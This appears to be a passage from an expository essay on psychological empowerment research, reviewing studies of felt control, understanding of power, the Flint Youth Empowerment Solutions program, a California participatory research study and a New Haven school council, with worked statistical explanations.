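For someone with average participation (1.69), the effect of class on understanding is about −0.08 at an alienation score of 2, −0.02 at a middling score of 3, and +0.04 at a score of 4. So better-off people scored lower on understanding if they weren't very alienated, and slightly higher if they were. At an alienation score of 2, a person one standard deviation above average on both income and education would score about 0.17 points below a person of average class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pattern is real, but it is much weaker than −0.157 implies and doesn't hold for everybody.

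The relationship between participation and understanding of power varied with class. Among people one standard deviation below average on both income and education, each extra point of participation was associated with about 0.08 more points of understanding. Among people one standard deviation above average on both, it was associated with about 0.04 fewer. Speer and three other researchers reported a similar pattern in 2013 among 562 residents involved in organizing in five American communities. Participation was associated with felt control at every income level, but with understanding only among people with low incomes. Both analyses used people from five organizing communities, quite possibly the same five, so the later one may not be an independent check.

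In the 2013 analysis, residents at every income level who saw their organization as a bridge to other groups in the wider community scored higher on understanding. Feeling connected to the organization itself made no difference. People may learn how a city works more through contact with other groups than through loyalty to their own.

### Why people with less power may understand it better

Christens and colleagues think disadvantaged people are likely to understand power better because they have experienced injustice more often. Suppose two tenants in different parts of a city each report a broken boiler. One gets an inspection within days and has no reason to wonder how the housing office sets its priorities. The other waits for months, hears that a building across town was fixed in a week, and starts asking who owns that building.

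The same reasoning helps explain why better-off people feel more in control. Officials may well respond more to people with money and degrees, and if they do, those people's confidence is accurate.

Peterson, Hamme and Speer (2002) had earlier found a similar difference by race in *Cognitive empowerment of African Americans and Caucasians*. They extended the Detroit research on perceived control to understanding, which they divided into power through relationships, political functioning and the shaping of ideology. At every level of participation, African Americans scored higher than white participants on relationships and ideology. Participation was not directly related to understanding in either group. If people had learned about power mainly by attending meetings, those who attended more should have scored higher, so the result fits better with people bringing knowledge from their daily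 lives. The researchers reported no such difference on political functioning, which sounds closest to how officials behave, so the advantage may be limited to some kinds of understanding.

Alienation is harder to explain. Christens and colleagues suggest that learning about power is itself alienating because it makes people more aware of unjust policies. The link between understanding power and alienation was strongest among better-off people, who they think have the most to lose psychologically when their view of the world changes. For example, a lawyer who discovers that the zoning board quietly favors a few developers has to give up a belief in its fairness that a poorer neighbor may never have held.

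That is plausible, but so is the reverse. Someone who is lonely and distrustful for other reasons might readily agree that influential people keep issues out of the news. A general habit of agreeing with statements could also raise alienation and understanding scores together. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised felt control scores, and the more alienated participants scored low on felt control. But participants were surveyed only once, so the results fit all of these explanations.

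Based on these results, the researchers advised programs in better-off communities to concentrate on teaching people how power works, and to watch for the sharp rise in alienation that may follow. They advised programs in poorer communities to concentrate on getting people to take part, because people there are likely to understand power already and may have less need for teaching. The advice about participation is sensible, since participation goes with felt control at every class level. The advice to teach less is riskier, because it assumes that people who agree with general statements about power also know how to deal with particular institutions. A poor tenant may know that the housing office favors landlords and still not know which form starts an inspection.

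### Critical and hopeful

In the five initiatives, people who scored high on either felt control or understanding of power often didn't score high on the other. Regression describes averages, so it can't show how many people scored high on both. Campaign leaders have a strong interest in that number, because they need members who see clearly what they are up against and still think they can win.

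Christens, Collura and Tahir (2013), in *Critical Hopefulness*, looked for such people among 1,322 adults. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains a small number of hidden groups whose members tend to answer in similar ways. The researcher sees only the answers, and a computer works backward to the groups. The basic formula for the probability of any particular set of answers is:

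*P(answers) = Σ (share of people in group k) × P(first answer in group k) × P(second answer in group k) × …*

The sum runs over all the groups. The computer tries different group sizes and answer probabilities until the formula fits the real answers as well as possible. Researchers repeat this with two groups, three groups and so on, then choose a number that fits well without adding groups for little benefit.

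Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people agree with each of two statements, and in the second, 20% do. The probability that a person is in the first group and agrees with both statements is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the second group, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that someone who agrees with both statements belongs to the first group is therefore 0.32 out of 0.34, or about 94%.

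Christens, Collura and Tahir found four groups, which they described as relatively critical but alienated, uncritical but hopeful, uncritical and alienated, and critical and hopeful. "Critical" means scoring high on understanding of power. "Hopeful" means feeling able to influence public life, a reference to Zimmerman's learned hopefulness. They used "alienated" for people low on felt control, so the term differs slightly from the seven-item alienation scale used in the five initiatives.

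Hopefulness here also has a narrower meaning than in ordinary use. *From collective restriction to critical action* (2026), which tests whether hope helps explain why people act against injustice, describes psychological hope as the belief that one has the tools, ability and agency to reach future goals. A nurse could have plenty of this hope about her career but none about city hall, and she would probably end up in one of the alienated groups.

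The four groups are the possible combinations of high and low scores on two scales, so finding them isn't surprising. Their sizes matter more. Looking back on the earlier research, Christens, Byrd and colleagues (2018) noted that relatively few people in adult samples combined high understanding with high hopefulness, which agrees with the divergence in the five initiatives. But the 2013 sample was an unusual group of active community leaders from a single state, 94% of them non-Hispanic white, with more education and higher incomes than the state's population. If better-off people do tend to have more confidence than understanding, we would expect few people in a sample like this to have both.

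The 2018 study *Critical Hopefulness Among Urban High School Students* examined 389 students in the northeastern United States. The analysis produced seven groups, and a larger share of the students than of the adult leaders fell into groups that were both critical and hopeful. Students who identified as Hispanic or Latinx were more likely than others to be in one of these critical and hopeful groups. The seven groups also differed in sense of community, civic engagement and concern for social justice.

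The two studies can be compared only roughly. Their samples differ in age, ethnicity, income and place, so it is impossible to tell which of these explains the different results. Each study also defines its groups relative to its own sample, so a student classed as critical in one analysis might be classed as average in the other. One analysis uses seven groups and the other four, which also changes where the boundaries fall. The safest conclusion is that critical hopefulness is uncommon among privileged community leaders and more common among teenagers in at least one urban setting, and that its two components can occur together.

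Neither analysis used action to form the groups. Schwarzenthal, Baysu and colleagues (2023) came closer by grouping 663 German adolescents, about 13 years old on average, by how critically they thought about society and what they intended to do. They used a different measure, which came from research on critical consciousness, Freire's idea of learning to recognize injustice in order to change it. They found three profiles, including one they called "uncritical" and another they called "armchair", a label that suggests thinking critically without much intention to act.

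### Knowledge or a view of politics

All the results on understanding depend on the scale, but no researcher has checked the right answer to any of its statements. A person who agrees that change "almost always results in conflict" scores higher than one who disagrees. But the person who disagrees may live in a town where the traffic department puts in a crosswalk whenever a few parents ask politely, and may understand that town perfectly well.

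The statements also reflect one side of an old debate. Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz had opponents among political scientists, including Nelson Polsby, who criticized the idea that a single elite runs a community from behind the scenes. A resident who had read Polsby and agreed with him might well disagree that influential people keep many issues out of the news. She would get a lower score for that answer, even though she had thought harder about local power than most people.

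The emphasis on groups and conflict also resembles what organizers teach. Saul Alinsky, whose 1971 handbook *Rules for Radicals* influenced many of them, saw conflict as a normal part of winning anything. A high score could therefore mean that someone has absorbed an organizing campaign's outlook. The five initiatives provide some evidence against this, because the most active members should then have agreed with these statements more than the rest, and on average they didn't. But the scores were so close to the top of the scale that a difference would have been hard to see.

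The link with alienation fits the suspicion better. Distrust of politics should go with feeling isolated and powerless, but it is less obvious why knowing how a planning committee works would. The class results also fit, since people whom institutions have treated badly have good reason to distrust them.

The general view of power that the scale measures can be correct and useful. If local change usually does require people to act together, a resident who believes this will waste less time on letters that nobody answers. Zimmerman's interactional component also goes beyond facts such as office phone numbers to include a critical understanding of how a setting works, which is partly a view. But the scale cannot distinguish a correct view from an unexamined one, and confidence in a wrong view would make it harder to act well.

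More recent versions of the scale still have this problem, partly because researchers designed the tests for a different one. Speer, Peterson and colleagues, in *Youth Cognitive Empowerment*, adapted the scale for high school students and tried it in one urban school in the Northeast. Using confirmatory factor analysis, they found an adequate fit for a model in which the items still formed three parts that together reflected one overall quality. Lardier, Opara and colleagues (2020), in *The Cognitive Empowerment Scale*, tested the scale's structure among urban youth because nobody had yet checked whether it differed between Black and Hispanic or Latinx young people. Such tests are useful for comparing scores, but factor analysis shows only that people answer related items in related ways. Items stating mistaken beliefs would pass the same test if people tended to hold those beliefs together.

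Speer, Peterson and colleagues also followed the nomological approach that Zimmerman recommended and found, as they had expected, that students who scored high on understanding cared more about social justice. But the same result would be expected if the scale measured political outlook, since students on the left would presumably agree that the powerful shape public opinion and say they care about injustice. A better test would look for something that knowledge predicts and opinion doesn't. Before a campaign starts, researchers could ask residents who will make the decision and what is likely to sway that person, and later check who was right.

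In *A Latent Class Analysis of Cognitive Empowerment and Ethnic Identity*, Lardier, Barrios and colleagues related understanding of power to felt control without relying on a link to participation. They grouped people by both their understanding and their ethnic identity, and found five groups that differed in their sense of leadership and policy control. Most participants were moderate to high on both. Because the groups combined understanding with ethnic identity, the differences in felt control could come from either one. A strong ethnic identity might give people both a shared account of injustice and a group to act with, which would explain how someone could become critical without becoming alienated, but this is only a guess.

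Interviews avoid some of the problems of agree-or-disagree statements because people have to explain power in their own words. For *Critical Reflection and Cognitive Empowerment among Youth Involved in Community Organizing* (2023), Christens, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 19 current and former members of a youth organizing initiative in San Bernardino, California, all of whom identified as Latinx. Most could clearly describe how power works and why their community's problems exist, and those involved longest showed this understanding much more strongly. The researchers attribute it to repeated cycles of action and reflection, in which young people research an issue, try to change something and discuss what happened.

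This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat result for participation in the five initiatives, because the two studies measured different things. The telephone survey asked how often people went to meetings, while the interviews compared people who had spent more or less time in a program designed to make them think about what they were doing. The young people who stayed may also have been the ones who already understood the most. With only 19 people and no interviews from before they joined, the researchers could not tell whether this or the program explained the result.

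## A youth program in Flint, Michigan, that aimed at all three components

Zimmerman and his colleagues at the University of Michigan worked with community partners and young people in Flint to develop Youth Empowerment Solutions, an after-school program for middle school students built around the three components. Students practice leading, study their neighborhood, and then plan and carry out a project to improve it. Over several decades, Flint had lost more than 70,000 car industry jobs and about half its population, and it ranked among the most violent American cities of its size.

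The program was originally meant to reduce violence. *Youth Empowerment Solutions for Peaceful Communities* (Zimmerman, Stewart and colleagues, 2011) describes a curriculum that prepares adolescents to prevent violence by changing their community. This partly answers Rappaport's objection to prevention programs, since the young people whom officials might regard as the problem choose what to work on, though university researchers wrote the lesson plans.

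### Six units and a project

The first published version, which the University of Michigan announced in *YES Curriculum* (2011), ran for 16 weeks after school, with projects in the summer. The current version has 34 sessions, according to the program's website, *Centering Youth in Community Violence Prevention*.

The sessions fall into six units. In the first, students agree on group rules, take on leading roles and finish a small project, so that they have done something together before the harder work begins. In the second, they study the community by touring it by car and using Photovoice, a method in which people photograph local conditions and discuss the pictures. They look for things that help or hinder young people's development. The third unit covers how people improve neighborhoods and how particular actions might help.

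In the fourth unit, students practice speaking with adults, learn about differences in power between people, and interview adult volunteers who could work with them as advocates. In the fifth, the group turns an idea into a proposal with goals, a budget and a timeline, and looks for support in the community. In the last unit, the students carry out the project, discuss how it went, and celebrate.

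Local after-school teachers ran the sessions. The researchers trained them in the theory and in letting students make decisions, then sent observers to rate them on a scale from 1 to 5. Teachers averaged about 4.9 for speaking respectfully, 4.24 for sharing control and 4.16 for giving students chances to lead. These scores are high, though sharing control was unsurprisingly harder than speaking respectfully.

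The curriculum covers all three components, but it covers the interactional component unevenly. Students learn to find resources and deal with adults, but they may not learn who makes decisions about the neighborhood, such as which city office might block a project they have planned and budgeted. Wisconsin 4-H, in *Youth Empowerment Solutions Curriculum*, reviewed the material for its own program on young people in government. It noted a weaker emphasis on governance and suggested adding links to local government.

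### Nine measures for three components

In *Psychological Empowerment Among Urban Youth* (2016), Eisman, Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether the three components could be measured in students of this age. They surveyed 367 students aged 11 to 16, with an average age just under 13, who had signed up for after-school programs in Flint and the surrounding county. Of these, 46% were African American and 32% were white. All of them took the survey before starting the program, so the results show how the components are related in students who had not yet taken part, but not what effect the program has.

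| Component | Measure | Items | What students reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrapersonal | Leadership efficacy | 3 | Whether they can lead groups and organize people |
| | Civic efficacy | 3 | Whether they can help to make their community better |
| | Self-esteem | 5 | Whether they feel satisfied with themselves |
| Interactional | Mentor support | 5 | How often a mentor encourages, advises or helps them |
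| | Adults as resources | 3 | How many adults they know who could help with a local problem |
| | Resource mobilization | 4 | Whether they know what a community project needs and can find it |
| Behavioral | Leadership behavior | 3 | How often they lead groups and organize people |
| | Community engagement | 4 | Whether they volunteer and help people in the neighborhood |
| | School engagement | 4 | The same for their school |

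Some of these choices depart from the theory. Self-esteem isn't specific to any setting, and it was the measure most weakly tied to the intrapersonal component. None of the intrapersonal items covers whether officials or teachers would listen, so the policy control half of the sociopolitical control scale is missing. The interactional items mostly concern support. A student with a supportive aunt can score well on five of the twelve without understanding how the city works.

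### What a higher-order factor adds

A factor is a hidden quality that would explain why people's scores on several measures rise and fall together. A higher-order factor would explain, in turn, why several factors rise and fall together. Here each component is a factor behind three measures, and psychological empowerment is the higher-order factor behind the three components:

*measure = a × component + error*

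*component = b × psychological empowerment + remainder*

The numbers *a* and *b* are called loadings. On a standardized scale, a loading close to 1 means the hidden quality accounts for nearly all the variation. Eisman and colleagues estimated that the intrapersonal, interactional and behavioral components had loadings on psychological empowerment of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96, respectively.

The model reproduced the observed relations among the nine measures well. The usual test of the gap between model and data gave a chi-square of 32.68 with 22 degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of ways in which the model could have turned out wrong. The *p*-value was 0.07, so a gap this big could easily arise by chance. Two standard indices put the result on a fixed scale. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and smaller is better:

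*RMSEA = √[(32.68 − 22) ÷ (22 × 366)] ≈ 0.04*

The 366 is the number of students minus one. CFI compares the model with one in which none of the measures are related. It was 0.99, and the best possible value is 1.

These figures are good, but they are not evidence for the higher-order factor. Eisman and colleagues also fitted a model with three correlated components and no higher-order factor, and its fit was identical. This was expected because a higher-order factor has three loadings to explain the three correlations among the components, so the loadings can almost always be chosen to match the correlations exactly.

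The higher-order model can fail in one way, by requiring an impossible loading. For example, if understanding correlated 0.6 with both confidence and action, but confidence and action correlated only 0.2 with each other, the loading for understanding would have to be about 1.34, which is impossible on this scale. Eisman and colleagues checked for this and found that their loadings were all possible. With only three components, the case for a single higher-order quality rests on that check, the strength of the correlations between the components, and the theory.

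The correlations between the components were very strong, from 0.83 to 0.92, so there may be only one component. A model with a single factor behind all nine measures also fit fairly well (RMSEA 0.050, CFI 0.97). The three-component model fit statistically significantly better, though not by a large margin.

The two strongest correlations among the nine measures are between civic efficacy and resource mobilization (about 0.64) and between leadership efficacy and leadership behavior (about 0.54). Both pairs cross the boundary between components, while measures of the same component correlate only between 0.20 and 0.50. The wording explains this well enough, since the leadership efficacy and leadership behavior questions cover the same three activities, one set measuring ability and the other frequency. Eisman and colleagues made an exception in the model for each of these pairs after a first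 attempt fitted poorly, and the good fit depends on those two exceptions.

### The abstract's two statements about aggression

The researchers had expected students with more psychological empowerment to be kinder and less aggressive. The paper's abstract is inconsistent about aggression. It reports that psychological empowerment was "negatively associated with aggressive behavior" and, a few lines later, that there was no association. In the results section, the standardized coefficient for aggression was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, which is not statistically significant, and in the discussion the researchers treat their expectation as unmet. The study therefore found no link with aggression, though it can't exclude a weak one.

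The coefficient for prosocial behavior, meaning helpful and considerate conduct, was 0.61 and clearly significant. Part of that association comes from overlap between the two measures, since the behavioral component includes students' reports of helping people in need in their neighborhood and the prosocial measure includes their reports of often offering to help others.

### Do the components show empowerment or make it up?

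In the model that Eisman and colleagues used, psychological empowerment comes first and the components are its symptoms. Statisticians call this a reflective model. In 2014 N. Andrew Peterson, who had worked on the scales for felt control and for understanding of power, argued that researchers had adopted this model without asking whether it suited the concept, and that it was the wrong one. The alternative is a formative model, in which the components make up psychological empowerment:

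*psychological empowerment = w₁ × intrapersonal + w₂ × interactional + w₃ × behavioral*

Social class, which Christens and colleagues measured by adding income and education, is an example of something made up of its parts. A person who gets a raise moves up in class without acquiring a degree, and the idea of class still makes sense even though some educated people are poor. A fever is an example of the reflective kind. If a person has one, every working thermometer should show it, and a thermometer that gives a different reading from the rest is probably broken.

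The choice of model changes how to interpret the five organizing initiatives, where felt control and understanding of power diverged. Under a reflective model, that divergence means that a measure is faulty or that no single quality lies behind the components. Under a formative model, it is not surprising, because someone who feels capable but understands little is partly empowered. A program that raises psychological empowerment should raise all the components if they are symptoms of it, but if they are ingredients, a program has to supply each one separately.

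Two Portuguese studies tested the question and got different results. Miguel, Ornelas and Maroco (2015), in *Defining psychological empowerment construct*, surveyed adults who had enrolled in or completed a program that formally recognizes what people have learned outside school, and found that a reflective model fitted better. *Validating the formative nature of psychological empowerment construct* studied 861 young people in community organizing, and its results favored a formative model. It included a fourth, relational component, which Christens had proposed in 2012 and which covers working with others, bridging social divisions and helping others gain influence.

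The fourth component is useful because it makes a real test possible. If one hidden quality produces four scores, their correlations must obey a rule:

*r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄*

Suppose the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the left side is 0.72 × 0.42 and the right side is 0.63 × 0.48, and both are about 0.30. If the two sides differ by more than chance would allow, a single quality is not producing the scores. The tetrad analysis in the study of 861 young people uses this idea. With three components there is no such equation to check.

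Peterson's case seems stronger, mainly because it is easy to think of someone who gains understanding and nothing else. But the weights in the formative model usually come from how well the components predict some outcome, so psychological empowerment may mean something different in a study of voting than in a study of school grades. The model also makes the theory harder to refute, since no correlation among the components, high or low, would count against it. The model's supporters would need to show that the three components together predict something that no single component does.

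### Why the components went together in Flint

The most likely reason is that the interactional items differed. In the organizing initiatives, they were statements about power, and the bad experiences that lead people to agree with them may also lower their confidence. In the Flint study, the items covered mentors, helpful adults and resources, and a student with more of these has good reason to feel more capable and more opportunity to act. Eisman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes understanding with relationships and that later research should separate them. Speer and colleagues, who adapted the power items for high school students, observed that research had largely neglected the interactional component among young people.

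Some of the difference is statistical. The correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 are between hidden factors, from which the model has removed measurement error. The regressions for the organizing initiatives used ordinary scores, which include that error, and the scores for understanding bunched near the top of the scale.

The items can't be the whole explanation, because Miguel and colleagues used scales of felt control and understanding of power much like those in the organizing initiatives and still found that the components reflected one higher-order factor. Their participants were not recruited through organizing campaigns. Perhaps felt control and understanding of power are correlated in most people, but not in those who have tested their understanding by trying to influence a city council. No study has compared the two groups directly.

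### The program against the usual after-school activities

The same 367 students then took part in a four-year evaluation in 13 schools, which Zimmerman, Eisman and colleagues report in *Youth Empowerment Solutions* (2018). The 2016 paper mentions six schools, though the students appear to be the same. The researchers planned to assign students at random either to the program or to whatever their school normally offered after classes.

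Many schools were too small for random assignment. Where at least 12 students signed up, the researchers randomly assigned 124 to the program and 114 to the usual activities. Where 5 to 11 signed up, all of them joined the program, because the group exercises need at least five people. Another 47 students, at schools with no other after-school activities, also joined the program. The program had 249 students in total and the comparison group had 118, and about two-thirds of all these students were randomly assigned.

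Observers also found that some teachers had let comparison students attend program sessions, in some cases because they had lost track of which students were in which group. This would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect the program had.

The researchers found no effect of the program when they compared students by their originally assigned groups. The number of sessions students attended did not predict psychological empowerment or behavior either. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so readers can't tell whether the study could have missed a modest benefit.

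The positive results come from a different analysis. At the end, students reported whether they had done each of five activities typical of the program. About 58% had planned a summer project, 47% had learned about cultural traditions, 41% had identified community assets, 31% had worked with a neighborhood advocate and 19% had used Photovoice. Students who reported more of these activities scored higher on psychological empowerment (a standardized coefficient of 0.29), and students with higher empowerment scores reported more prosocial behavior (0.55). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.16 on prosocial behavior. The indirect effects on academic effort and responsible decision making were 0.11 and 0.17.

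The indirect effects on bad behavior were tiny, at −0.05 for delinquency and −0.04 for aggression. The effect on aggression was significant only in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks for an effect only in the expected direction.

The researchers argue that what students took in matters more than how often they attended, and other evaluations have found attendance a poor predictor. That is a fair point, but comparing students by what they remember doing is no longer a randomized comparison. Confident, sociable students are more likely to join in with the neighborhood advocate and to recall it afterward. The analysis controlled for students' earlier behavior but not for their earlier psychological empowerment, though the first survey had measured it. Controlling for earlier behavior seems to matter. The link between the activities and psychological empowerment was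 0.41 in the model for aggression and delinquency, which did not adjust empowerment for earlier behavior, and 0.29 in the model for prosocial outcomes, which did.

The 2018 analysis combined the three components into one score, so it can't show which of them changed, but comparing the averages in the two papers gives a rough idea. All nine measures rose between the first survey and the last. The largest gain was in how many adults students knew who could help with a local problem, from 3.24 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. Leadership behavior rose only from 3.34 to 3.39, and leadership efficacy, civic efficacy and self-esteem each rose by about a tenth of a point. But these averages pool the program students with the comparison students, who may have met more adults by attending something after school.

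According to the University of Michigan's more confident summary, *Youth Empowerment Solutions*, the program increases psychological empowerment and responsible decision making and reduces aggressive and delinquent behavior. This describes the analysis of activities reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the comparison between assigned groups. *Longitudinal Effects of Youth Empowerment Solutions* (Thulin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later evaluated the program over a longer period and reported improvements in both aggression and prosocial behavior.

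A newer trial is testing an adapted version of the program that also addresses bullying. According to TrialX, a site that lists clinical trials, the researchers meant to randomize whole schools, but the pandemic and practical difficulties with the schools led them to compare matched schools instead. The new trial will therefore also lack full randomization. BiotechHunter's *YES* lists 512 participants and a completion date of November 30, 2026.

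### Student researchers in California

*The Impact of Participatory Research on Urban Teens* (Ozer and Douglas, 2012) came closer to a clean experiment and treated the parts of psychological empowerment separately. The study included 401 students, about 16 years old on average, in five public high schools in a California city. All had chosen an elective class that trains students to help other students. For the first six weeks, every class got the same lessons on teamwork, communication and social justice. Then some classes mentored their peers, while the others researched a problem at school and tried to change it.

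The research classes drew an "issue tree", with problems on sticky notes as the leaves and suspected causes as the roots, then argued and voted to choose a topic. Their topics included school lunches, cyberbullying, dropping out and the state of the bathrooms. They ran surveys and interviews, then took whatever action they could in the time left. Teachers steered them toward problems where they might win something small.

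Ozer and Douglas surveyed students at the start and after one semester, then surveyed the half who stayed on again after a year. The table shows how much more students gained in the research classes than in the mentoring classes, on a four-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Scale | Closest component | Extra gain, one semester | Extra gain, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
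| Sociopolitical skills | Interactional | 0.08* | 0.12* |
| Participatory behavior | Behavioral | 0.09 | 0.15* |
| Motivation to influence school or city | Intrapersonal | 0.10* | −0.03 |
| Perceived control | Intrapersonal | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Self-esteem | None | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Students who did research gained more in skills than students in the peer mentoring classes and, by the end of the year, more in participation. They were more motivated after one semester, but not after a year. Perceived control rose no more than it did in the mentoring classes. The gains were small, but the comparison was demanding because peer mentoring is also meant to develop young people.

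The sociopolitical skills scale only partly measures understanding. It includes "I know how school rules and policies are made at my school", which is close to what Zimmerman had in mind, but also "I am often a leader in groups". Nobody checked whether the students knew how the rules were made.

The perceived control items asked mainly about the setting, for example whether "Students have a say in what happens at this school". Ozer and Douglas suggest that doing research may have taught students how hard change is. Some groups met resistance from administrators over changes to the dress code, and the school district turned out to control lunch policy. In group interviews, one student said that students could make a difference, then added, "We haven't really made a difference", and said that the class had at least learned the process. If this explanation is right, the score stayed flat partly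 because students had correctly learned how hard change was, and a program might have raised it by keeping them away from the real obstacles.

There are other possibilities. Many students skipped the perceived control items, so after one semester only 114 students in the research classes had usable scores, compared with 165 for participation. That makes the estimate less certain than the others. The research classes also started with lower grades and more African American students than the other group, though neither was related to the outcomes. Ozer and Douglas cite an earlier seven-week program in which young people talked with adults in prisons and psychiatric hospitals and then campaigned for healthier schools and communities. Its evaluators did find a gain in perceived control, though they had doubts about their measures.

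The Flint program could not have shown a result like the one in California because its survey had no question about whether people in charge would listen. Its civic efficacy items are about whether a student can help make the community better, and a student could still believe that after the city turned down the group's proposal.

### What happens to the school or neighborhood

In both evaluations, students tried to change a place, but the researchers reported changes in the students, as is typical. For *Beyond the Individual*, Fernández Carrasco, Carrillo Bestagno and colleagues (2026) searched two databases for studies of adolescent empowerment programs that reported results beyond the individual. From 2,292 records, they included 32 studies, 13 of them from North America. Most used interviews or mixed methods, and few followed people over time.

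At the group level, these studies describe mutual support, learning together and sharing decisions. At the community level, they describe young people helping design services or gaining public recognition, and sometimes shifts in who holds power. Yet most put psychological outcomes first and treat the group or community as the background to individual change. The reviewers mention several explanations from earlier work, including that individual change is easier to measure and that funders ask for it. They also note that programs for adolescents often depend on adults to mediate, which may limit what young people can set up and keep going themselves.

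The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and it left out those that looked only at psychological empowerment, so it can't show how often programs raise any of the three components. It does show that the field has measured little of what young people's projects achieve. A class that got the dress code changed could score the same on the Flint or California scales as a class whose request the principal turned down.

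## A public school that invited participation but kept the final say

In 1970 a group of teachers in New Haven, Connecticut, founded High School in the Community, an alternative public school with no principal and a strong commitment to equality. Parents and students came to feel more able to influence the school. The teachers created a council to share governing with them, but its influence faded within a few years and the teachers ended up making most of the decisions. Gruber and Trickett (1987) followed the council through its first four years in *Can We Empower Others?*. Judith Gruber was a political scientist and Edison Trickett a psychologist, and they took the political scientist's view of empowerment, defining it as the decision-making power people actually have, however empowered they feel.

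### Fifteen equal votes

The council first met in January 1971, with five parents, five students and five teachers, each with one vote. Its bylaws gave it authority over the budget, hiring and firing, discipline, attendance, curriculum and admissions. The teachers wanted to share power, but they also needed parents' support because the school was under attack from outside, and involving parents helped it meet the guidelines for federal funds. On paper, parents and students together could outvote the teachers on anything.

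At first, the council overruled the teachers. In its first year it decided not to admit ninth graders, against the wishes of most of the faculty. One year it insisted on interviewing applicants for teaching jobs, then rejected every candidate for one position.

Gruber took verbatim notes at every meeting, and the researchers interviewed the council members and all the teachers each year. The notes show that teachers raised well over two-thirds of the issues, and that many parents and students spoke only when asked. When a teacher invited the council to set criteria for a new English teacher, the parents mainly asked what the staff thought. In spring 1971 the teachers asked the council to approve an attendance policy that was already in effect. In early 1973 they reorganized the school's administration without telling the council. Over a third of the meetings in the last two years of the study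 lacked a quorum.

Gruber and Trickett think the teachers took over the council without intending to. Teachers were at the school all day, knew what was going on, and had to carry out whatever the council decided. In spring 1972 a parent suggested changing from quarters to trimesters. A teacher replied that it was "dangerous" for the council to consider this before the faculty had, since the faculty would have to make it work, and the council took no action. The school's dislike of formal leadership weakened the council further. The chair changed hands often and did little beyond calling and running meetings, so nobody made sure that committees delivered their reports or that anyone acted on resolutions.

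Information affected how much influence parents and students had. After the school lost several days to a teachers' strike in 1973, the faculty proposed a new schedule. Student members of the council knew how other students would probably react, and the council revised the proposal substantially. On the budget, parents and students had the authority but not the information, and they felt they could do little more than review the teachers' proposals. This is some of the best evidence that the interactional component of psychological empowerment, a person's understanding of how a setting works, matters for actual power.

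### What the parents and students may have gained

Zimmerman discussed the school in his 1995 article on the three components. He noted that parents and students had gained some sense of empowerment but not the power to change policy. He suggested that they may still have become more confident, learned how the school worked and organized others, which would be a gain in each component. He concluded that actual power is sufficient for psychological empowerment but not necessary.

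Zimmerman raised these gains as possibilities, and the study did not find them among the council members. In the wider evaluation of the school, the researchers did find that parents and students believed more strongly that they could influence things they disliked there. Gruber and Trickett credit this to the school as a whole, where, for example, students developed part of their own curriculum and teachers visited new students' parents at home. The belief may well have been accurate, because a student can have a say in her own courses while having almost none in who teaches them.

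The evidence on the council members is mostly discouraging. Students reported feeling isolated and condescended to by the adults. The council had no staff or budget, so its parents and students lacked the means to organize the people they represented. On learning how the school worked, one father said it was hard for parents to attend a meeting every two weeks "and feel they know enough to decide."

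Yet some members clearly learned something. One parent complained that parents and students were "captives of the teacher group who bring up the agenda," and that they didn't know a problem existed unless the staff raised it. This fits the argument of the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz that powerful people often win by keeping issues from a vote. The parent understood an important fact about the school and had good reason to feel less in control because of it. Ozer and Douglas suspected that something similar had happened to their student researchers in California, whose perceived control stayed flat.

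One half of Zimmerman's conclusion, that actual power is sufficient for psychological empowerment, doesn't fit his own definition of it. Someone who inherits a controlling share of a company immediately has a great deal of power over it, but she may have no idea how it works and be too timid to attend a board meeting.

The claim that psychological empowerment doesn't require power is easier to defend, but it depends on what a person feels confident about. If a parent believes she can change the school budget but has no power over it, she partly misunderstands how the school sets it. So without power, she can be psychologically empowered only if she partly misunderstands the school or if her confidence is about something narrower, such as speaking well at meetings. The sociopolitical control scale can measure this narrower confidence because it scores leadership competence separately from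 policy control. But a high score that comes from leadership competence alone doesn't show that a person can affect policy, or even that she believes she can.

### Riger's two objections

In a 1993 critique of empowerment theory, the psychologist Stephanie Riger objected that the theory treats a feeling of power as actual power. Nelson and Prilleltensky (2005), in *Community and Power*, summarize her fear that empowerment would become one more psychological variable, leading to changes in individuals instead of society. High School in the Community seems to fit her objection well, since people felt more influential while the teachers went on making the decisions.

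This is only partly right as a criticism of the three-component definition. The definition also requires understanding and action, so someone who feels powerful but doesn't know who makes the decisions is not fully empowered in Zimmerman's sense. But none of the three components depends on whether the person's efforts succeed. A resident who was confident, well informed and active for ten years could lose every vote and still count as empowered.

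It is reasonable to leave results out of the definition, because whether a campaign wins depends on its opponents as well as its members. A definition based on winning would rank a skilled organizer facing a hostile council below a timid one facing a friendly council. Zimmerman's framework counts leverage over policy as an outcome for organizations, so researchers can measure it at that level. They go wrong when they measure only individuals and then conclude that a program gave people power.

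Riger's objection is stronger against the research on psychological empowerment than against its definition. Christens (2011), in *Toward Relational Empowerment*, noted that most studies had focused on the intrapersonal component, usually with some version of the sociopolitical control scale. Research that relies on such measures mostly captures felt control, even if the definition covers more.

Riger's other objection was that the theory prizes individual mastery over connection with others. *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement* quotes her describing a preference for "traditionally masculine concepts of mastery, power, and control" over communion and cooperation. She also argued that this way of thinking had led feminists to penalize women who put relationships at the center of their lives.

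The definition is less individualistic than this suggests. Zimmerman had already distinguished psychological empowerment from purely individual conceptions in 1990, and joining and organizing are part of the behavioral component. Speer and Peterson's scale for measuring understanding of power includes the statement "The only way I can have power is by connecting with others." Still, Riger's criticism seems right in that other people appear mainly as a means of getting influence. A council member gains nothing on any of the usual measures by dropping her own proposal because it is splitting the group, but she raises her leadership score by agreeing that "Other people usually follow my ideas."

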